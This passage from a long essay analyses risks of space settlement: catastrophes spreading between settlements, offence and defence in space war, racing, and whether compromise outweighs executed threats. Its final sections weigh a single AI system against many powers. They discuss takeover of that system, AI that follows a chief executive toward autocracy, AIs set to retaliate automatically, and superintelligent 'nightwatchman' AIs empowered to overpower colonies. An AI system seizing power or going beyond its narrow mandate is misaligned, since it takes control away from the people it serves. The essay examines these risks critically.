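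The actors may also resemble one another. Suppose a thousand settlements each have a one in a thousand chance of starting a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 37% if they act independently, but 99.9% if they all run the same AI system and would all make the same choice. Ord suggests binding every settlement to a common constitution, and others suggest sending AI monitors with the settlers. These measures would make the settlements less independent by design, but any flaw in the shared system would affect all of them.

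The risk also doesn't have to stay constant. If the risk to the whole civilisation is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Ord also points out that not every settlement needs dangerous technology. Some could add value without adding to N, either as robotic energy collectors or by housing people in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside.

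Finally, a catastrophe may not reach everything, because the expansion of space is accelerating and distant regions eventually lose all contact with one another. According to one reader of Stone's essay, our local group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100–150 billion years. Until then, settlers can't count on outrunning a disaster. If two probes leave Earth in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light, each would measure the other moving away at only 94% of the speed of light, so a signal or a bubble of vacuum decay from one can still catch the other.

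### Attack and defence across space

For the more ordinary dangers, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is the most detailed recent treatment of this question. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains its argument using two neighbouring civilisations that each control a galaxy and have the best technology known physics allows.

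The attackers could use the power of a galaxy's stars to fire lasers delivering a combined 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. The victims would get no warning. But if the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the attackers see each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could therefore hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course at random.

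*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, finds an error of ten orders of magnitude in Millidge's treatment of how laser beams spread, but accepts that his conclusion may still hold. If he underestimated the spreading, the correction would favour the defenders. Attackers would need a mirror, or a linked set of mirrors, about as wide as the Sun to focus visible light on a planet from a neighbouring galaxy.

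The attackers could instead launch projectiles at close to the speed of light and steer them on the way. But the defenders would have time to respond, and could make a projectile miss by giving it a small push early enough. An invasion fleet is even worse for the attackers, because it has to carry fuel to slow down, and its exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years. Braking with magnetic sails wouldn't hide the fleet, because the drag would make it glow, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026).

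The warning time depends on the projectile's speed and how far it travels. The table assumes that the defenders see the launch. Andromeda is the nearest large galaxy, and Epsilon Eridani is a star 10.5 light-years from Earth.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning from Andromeda | Warning from Epsilon Eridani | Energy per kilogram, compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 278,000 years | 14 months | 1 |
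| 99% | 25,000 years | 39 days | 4.7 times |
| 99.99% | 250 years | 9 hours | 54 times |

An attacker can therefore gain surprise with relatively little extra energy. Going from 90% to 99.99% of light speed takes 54 times as much energy but cuts the warning by a factor of about 1,100. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel so fast that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. However, at a comfortable acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, such a vessel could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, so it would struggle to follow a target that dodges.

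Distance also protects neighbours within one galaxy much less than it protects separate galaxies. Millidge's argument is therefore weaker for groups that divide up space, since they may well live a few light-years apart, at least at first. Wiblin adds that only civilisations that have prepared for an attack have the defensive advantage. To prepare, they would have to take their stars apart for fuel, scatter their people among billions of moving habitats and watch for hostile machines. A civilisation on a single planet, or one that has built everything around its sun, is an easy target.

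Stone thinks attackers will win in the end, because a self-replicating machine could study a target's defences and redesign itself to beat them. He can't think of a defence against that, though he concedes that most people he has discussed it with disagree. Finnveden puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%, and expects an advanced civilisation to find and destroy such machines while there are still few of them. Both agree that vacuum decay would be different. A defensive advantage lets whoever holds resources stop others from taking them, but it doesn't help against a weapon that destroys the resources themselves.

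### Racing without fighting

If defence is so strong that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it for billions of years, arriving early is extremely valuable. Wiblin expects a "cosmic land grab" to last a few million years and settle who owns almost everything. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that such competition favours settlers who use up what they find to reach the next place sooner.

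This could be very wasteful because extra speed takes so much energy. Even a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, needs a launch mass of 19 tonnes for every tonne it accelerates to 90% of light speed and then brings to a stop. At 99% of light speed, it needs 199 tonnes. The faster ship arrives only 9% sooner, but that is enough to win a race between otherwise equal civilizations.

In a standard economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Two identical contestants each do best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, so together they use up half of it, and ten identical contestants use up 90%.

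Losses on this scale seem unlikely in space, however, because groups can't use up galaxies they haven't reached. If a self-copying probe weighs a few tonnes, even 199 times its mass is tiny compared with a planet's. The waste becomes large only if settlers keep turning most of each new system into fuel for further launches, or if small probes are so fragile that the racers need large ones. If the groups agreed on borders before anyone left, they would have no reason to race.

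### Counting hostile civilisations

The wars in these scenarios could also be with aliens. Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, estimates that the Milky Way has 0.22 hostile civilisations. He lists 51 countries that invaded another between 1915 and 2022. He multiplies each country's share of the invasions by its share of world military spending, adds up the results, and divides by the world's 195 countries. This gives 0.026%, or 0.028% at the upper end of his range.

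Invasions became about 1.15% less frequent each year over the last half-century. Caballero extends this trend for 259.5 years, until humanity would use about 10¹⁶ watts and might be able to travel to nearby stars. By then, the probability of invasion falls to 0.0014%. Multiplying this by an upper estimate of 15,785 civilisations in the galaxy gives an expected 0.22 invading civilisations.

This estimate deserves very little weight. It uses each country's share of all invasions, so the 0.026% would be the same if every country had invaded others twice as often, and so it can't be the probability that a country, or a civilisation, will invade. The United States accounts for about two thirds of the figure. The number of civilisations is a guess, and nothing suggests that aliens would follow a trend in human wars.

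Caballero also makes a mistake in the final step. He divides the 0.22 hostile civilisations among 40 billion habitable planets and reports a 5.52 × 10⁻⁸% chance that any one planet we message has one, but his own inputs give a chance a hundred times smaller. Even so, a small number of hostile civilisations would not be very reassuring if one of them could trigger vacuum decay.

### From one per cent to nearly everything

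Except for the arms share in the middle rows, the shares in the table below are invented to show how much the result depends on who has the advantage. The arms share in those rows is 8.5%, the share of world output that countries spend on their armed forces and internal security today.

| Assumptions | Loss of reachable resources |
|---|---|
| Defence wins, and groups agree on borders early: 1% goes to guarding them | 1% |
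| Defence wins, but groups arm as today's countries do and burn another 10% in a race | About 19% |
| Attack wins, but destruction doesn't spread by itself: war ruins half of all systems, and the rest arm as today's countries do | About 54% |
| Any one of many independent actors can start destruction that spreads at almost light speed | Nearly everything it can reach |

Suppose that defence wins unless an unstoppable mechanism exists, that there is a 12–15% chance one does, and that someone would then trigger it early. The expected loss is then between 13% and 31%, depending on which of the first two rows describes the cases without such a mechanism. Most of the lower figure comes from the chance of an unstoppable mechanism, while more than half of the higher figure comes from arms and racing.

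These losses are shares of whatever the future would otherwise have been worth. If survivors could expect 10% of the best feasible value, the upper end of MacAskill's range, a 31% loss would lower that to 6.9%. The loss would also be smaller if the catastrophe came late, because a civilisation that had flourished for billions of years would already have achieved much of what it could.

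## Are the expected losses larger than the gains from compromise?

The risk of a few executed threats might be acceptable if compromise adds enough to the future's value. Will MacAskill considers compromise between people with different values the most likely route to a near-best future. But the gains from individual deals would range from almost nothing to many times what each side would otherwise get.

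### Deals between groups that want different things

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought explains how a small group can get most of what it values if others barely care about it. For example, a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it has only a tiny share of the world's wealth, but could get most of these coins because most owners would rather have the money. Similarly, if most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, and improving it takes few resources, a minority who do care could fund large improvements.

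Groups that settle space could differ in ways that make trade worthwhile. Some might want rocky planets to live on, while others only need energy. Some might care most about our solar system. Impatient groups could give up distant resources in return for ones they can use soon. If nobody knows whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious group could sell its claim to a group that doesn't mind the risk. Two groups can also share the same resources, as in the earlier example of a society that is both blissful and wise.

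Uncertainty about who will win a struggle can make the gains from compromise even larger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps only 1. Suppose each country values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each country would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, but they could agree to take 5,000 each.

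This gain shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. At even odds, the two countries' gambles are worth 200 units in total, so almost all of the 10,000 units are a gain from the deal. If one country has a 99% chance of winning, its gamble alone is worth about 9,100 units, which leaves less than 900 to gain.

### When everyone wants every galaxy

If both countries value resources linearly, the same deal gives them no more resources on average than the gamble. The gamble gives each an average of 5,000.5 units and the deal gives each 5,000, so the only reason to agree is to avoid the harm of the struggle. Some groups might prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of all the matter would give it half on average. He thinks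 such agents are rare.

Groups with linear values can still gain by creating something they both value, but not by much. If two groups with equal shares find a use of resources that both consider nearly perfect, each goes from half of the possible value to nearly all of it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that this doubling is the most two such groups can gain. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different value systems. In Tomasik's example of ecologists and animal welfarists, the deal raised each side's value from 50 to 60, a gain of only 20%.

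Having similar values doesn't necessarily increase the gains from compromise. In another example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. One act of worship can't satisfy both Annie and Bob, so each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia.

If the correct moral view is linear, its share of the future depends heavily on how many other people have linear preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists make up about 1 in N people overall, but about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences. If all altruists have roughly linear preferences, this implies that about one person in ten overall has such preferences.

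Suppose everyone starts with equal resources, and nine in ten people, none of them altruists, are happy to give up distant galaxies for a little more of what is nearby. Trade then leaves almost all resources to the remaining tenth, which includes the altruists, so the altruists' share rises almost tenfold. It rises from 1% to about 10% if one person in a hundred is an altruist, and from 0.1% to about 1% if one in a thousand is. If the altruists disagree about what is best, each of them would value the gain less.

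This tenfold gain disappears if everyone else comes to want every galaxy too. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways this could happen. Long reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could persuade more people to adopt linear views. Very rich people may also run out of ordinary things to buy and spend the rest of their money on things they can always want more of, such as copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or galaxies to collect. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only around $50 billion.

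A more optimistic assumption about other people's preferences gives a very different result. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers a world in which one person in 10,000 wants to fill space with many kinds of flourishing beings, and another one in 10,000 wants every galaxy for an incompatible purpose. Everyone else mostly cares about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. After an auction, the altruists own half of the more distant galaxies. Under the 10-in-N guess, altruists this rare would own only about 0.1%. The results differ by a factor of 500 because about one person in ten wants distant galaxies under the 10-in-N guess, but only one in 5,000 does in Forethought's example.

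People might also fail to make deals that would benefit them. Tomasik quotes a 2008 suggestion from Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could agree to cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that arranged such deals. Each side may overestimate how effective its campaign is, or may care more about showing loyalty than about changing policy. Better advice and reliable contracts would help with the first problem, but they wouldn't help if people mainly want to show loyalty.

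### Goods that everyone values a little

One kind of deal works especially well for people with linear preferences. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and doesn't value simulations of other people at all.

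Suppose a million people each control one galaxy, and each would use it to simulate themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gives up one galaxy of what they like best and gets a million galaxies of something they like a thousandth as much, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own values. Forethought calls such goods moral public goods. The gain from funding them keeps growing as more people join, unlike the gain from a hybrid good.

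Forethought's second example has $100 trillion of wealth and up to 10 billion people. They have a limited need for basics such as food and shelter, and they value simulations of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who controls the wealth | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
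| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination makes the outcome nearly twice as good by each person's own values. For someone who cares only about the shared good, it raises the outcome from worthless to 99% of the best possible value. So even if compromise adds only a little by most people's values, it could add a great deal by the correct moral view, as long as everyone gives that view's goals a little weight.

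It is hard to get people to fund a shared good, because each would prefer to leave it to everyone else. A single refusal can block a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, most can expect it to take effect without them. Someone could even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are probably the best solution.

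Coordination also makes no difference if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods regardless of price, as many seem to do today. And coordination could make threats easier, since an extorter can threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave the group worse off overall by the group's own values, but people who mainly want to prevent suffering would bear the risk of these threats and get less of the benefit.

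### How many executed threats would cancel the gain?

The comparison below uses round numbers for illustration and isn't anyone's published estimate. Suppose that, not counting executed threats, the future is worth 0.01 without compromise (the upper limit of MacAskill's 2022 estimate) and 0.075 with it (the middle of his current range). Compromise then adds 0.065.

If groups use a share f of all resources to carry out threats with a badness weight of k, the earlier formula gives the future under compromise a value of 0.075(1 − f) − kf. The gain vanishes when this falls to 0.01, which happens at

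f = (0.075 − 0.01)/(0.075 + k)

The table gives this threshold for several values of the future with compromise. Without compromise the future is worth 0.01 in every row.

| Value with compromise | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8% | 0.40% | 0.040% |
| 0.075 | 6.0% | 0.65% | 0.065% |
| 0.10 | 8.2% | 0.89% | 0.090% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 9.0% | 0.98% |

MacAskill guesses that bads deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods, which puts the threshold in the 0.075 row between 1.6% and 0.65%.

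The thresholds are much higher in the bottom row because compromise adds about 15 times as much there (0.99 instead of 0.065), while a given amount of deliberate suffering does the same harm in every row.

As before, only the average threat share matters, so a 10% chance that executed threats use 10% of all resources counts as a 1% share. At that share, if k is 1, the future's expected value is about 0.064, so compromise is still clearly worthwhile. If k is 10, the expected value is about −0.026, which is worse than both extinction and the future without compromise.

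If there is a 10% chance of large threats, compromise would usually look like a complete success, but if the threats occur and k is 10, the future would be worth about −0.93. Averaging these outcomes only works for linear views. On a bounded view, a certain loss of 1% of resources might be harmless, while a small chance of losing far more could be serious.

Surrendered resources are much less likely than executed threats to cancel the gain from compromise. Even if threateners used everything they received for worthless purposes, victims would have to give up about 87% of all resources for the future's value to fall from 0.075 to 0.01.

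### Credit and blame

These thresholds may overstate the gains from compromise. MacAskill raised his estimate after considering all the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, including the argument that some people will come to agree on the correct moral view and act on it. If half of the increase would have happened without any deals, the future is worth 0.0425 without compromise, and the threshold for a k of 10 falls from 0.65% to 0.32%. The effects of moral agreement and compromise are hard to separate, though, because compromise helps the correct view only if somebody holds it, and a small group that holds it may achieve little without compromise.

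We should also count against compromise only the executed threats that it adds. Groups can threaten each other without it, during an arms race or a war, or just because they have no treaty.

Suppose k is 10 and executed threats would use 0.5% of all resources without compromise. Compromise is then worthwhile as long as the threat share under compromise stays below about 1.1%. If that share is 1%, the future is worth −0.026 with compromise and −0.040 without it. Compromise is the better choice even though both futures are worse than extinction, so a case for negotiating doesn't show that the future will be good.

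Compromise could add or reduce threats, depending on what would happen without it. If one side would otherwise win everything quickly, compromise probably adds threats, because the winner would have no rivals left to threaten or be threatened by. But compromise could reduce threats if the alternative is a long rivalry among many sides that never reach an agreement, since they may threaten each other often and would have no laws or alliances to stop them.

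Agreements can also prevent wars, but this changes the result only slightly if the future without compromise is worth just 0.01, because even a war that destroyed everything would remove no more than that. For a k of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.65% to 0.74%.

Preventing war matters much more if people would use resources well even without a deal. In Tomasik's example, compromise is worth 0.6 and struggle 0.5, so with a k of 10 the gain from compromise falls to zero at a threat share of 0.94%. If struggle would also destroy a fifth of the future's value, its worth falls to 0.4 and the threshold doubles to 1.9%. People who expect a fairly good future in any case should therefore value compromise mainly for keeping the peace. Its main value is in improving how people use resources if they expect the future to be mostly wasted.

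### Many powers or one agreed system

Groups could divide space among themselves and remain independent, or they could build one system that acts for all of them. Some people think a single system would be safer. OscarD, replying to finm's forum post on dividing future resources, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), suggests that the United States and China build a joint superintelligent AI. Each country's values would have some influence through a "moral parliament" inside the system, where representatives of different moral views bargain over what it does.

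OscarD worries that if the two countries stay separate, they may fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. Trading off values may also be easier within one agent than between two, and the joint system could enforce its own terms. Another reader, Will Aldred, adds that a single system would be in a stronger position if it met aliens.

This could prevent many threats, because a faction without its own weapons or resources can't commit to harming anyone. But the countries would still have to negotiate the system's goals before building it, and they could threaten each other during those negotiations. A third reader, Michael Dickens, would prefer that countries able to cooperate this well agree not to build superintelligent AI until people broadly agree that they know how to make it safe.

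Independent powers would need some other way to enforce their agreements. Forethought suggests that both sides could grow at the same rate, so that neither can defeat the other, and respond to small violations with limited retaliation. They might delegate retaliation to AI systems that would carry it out even when it no longer helped. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both sides vulnerable by limiting their defences. Such arrangements may keep the peace, but they rely on threats, and a system that retaliates by mistake would cause the kind of loss that compromise was supposed to avoid.

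The main argument against a single system is that one person or a small group could take control of it. Power is still fairly widely distributed today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. But the first project to build artificial general intelligence might grow into a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that a private company's AI would by default follow either the company's chief executive or its governance rules, which aren't designed for political power. If the AI followed the chief executive, the likely result would be a de facto autocracy.

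A reply to *How to make the future better* quotes three reasons MacAskill has given for expecting a global dictator to be worse than shared power. First, people who manage to seize power are more likely to be ruthless or cruel. Second, a dictator doesn't have to defend their views in public, which removes an important source of moral progress. Third, if the dictator's values are wrong, nobody with better values has anything to trade.

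The commenter who quotes him disagrees with each point, arguing that taking over with the help of AI may depend more on technical foresight than on ruthlessness, that AI-generated persuasion could ruin public debate even if many people share power, and that a dictator might still find ways to cooperate with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. The point about public debate is a serious worry for any future, but the other two seem weaker, because someone still has to be willing to take over the world, and cooperation with distant civilisations is much more speculative than trade between neighbours.

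Both sides have a point, because adding people with power raises both the chance that somebody has unusually good values and the chance that somebody wants to destroy everything. *The value of moral diversity* combines the two effects in a model. The table shows the model applied to the earlier case, in which one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival who also wants every galaxy. A single destroyer reduces the future's value to zero.

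| People with power | No destroyers | One person in a million is a destroyer | One person in 10,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |

Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, and concludes that it would be best for between 10,000 and a million people to hold power. That range depends on guesses about how common each type of person is, and on the assumption that the people with power differ as much as randomly chosen humans. A group that seized power together would probably be more alike.

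The model may be too optimistic about large numbers of people in power because it assigns a destroyed future a value of zero. The model's destroyers include people who threaten to trigger vacuum decay to extort concessions. If an extorter creates suffering instead, the future's value can fall below zero. If one person in a million is a destroyer, changing the value of a destroyed future from 0 to −1 lowers the expected value from 0.43 to 0.42 with 10,000 people in power, but from 0.18 to −0.45 with a million.

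However, a society can give weight to many people's values without giving each of them the power to start a disaster alone. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to overpower the colony the probe founds. This "nightwatchman" would stop colonists from seizing others' resources, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and would otherwise let them govern themselves. The rule against suffering resembles the ban suggested earlier, and would cover the most harmful threats. Because the AI travels with the colonists, the proposal avoids the problem Torres raised in Nautilus, that help from a distant government would arrive far too late.

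A local enforcer would also make long-distance trade more reliable. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to create happy minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. Earl may be unable to tell from outside whether Andy's computers are running the copies. Even if Earl could detect cheating, the news would take over two million years to arrive, and by then Andy would have benefited from two million years of Earl's work. An enforcer in Andromeda could check what Andy's computers were running and make him keep the deal.

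The proposal has serious drawbacks. If the rules are bad and hard to change, every colony could be stuck with them. A flaw in a shared design could affect all the colonies at once, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one is faulty. The nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial site. The proposal's proponents would probably oppose it if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

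We can use the illustrative numbers from earlier to estimate how much risk of takeover might be acceptable. Suppose the future is worth 0.075 both under many independent powers that never carry out a threat and under a single system that works as intended. If the independent powers use 0.1% of all resources to carry out threats, and k is 10, the future's value falls by about 0.010. If someone seizes the single system and wastes nearly everything, leaving a future worth 0.01, the loss is 0.065. The single system is then better if the chance of a takeover is below about 15%.

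This limit falls to under 2% if k is 1, because the threats avoided are less harmful. It also falls sharply if whoever seizes the system would be cruel as well as wasteful. If k is 10 but a takeover would lead to a future worth −1, the single system is better only if the chance of a takeover is below about 0.9%.
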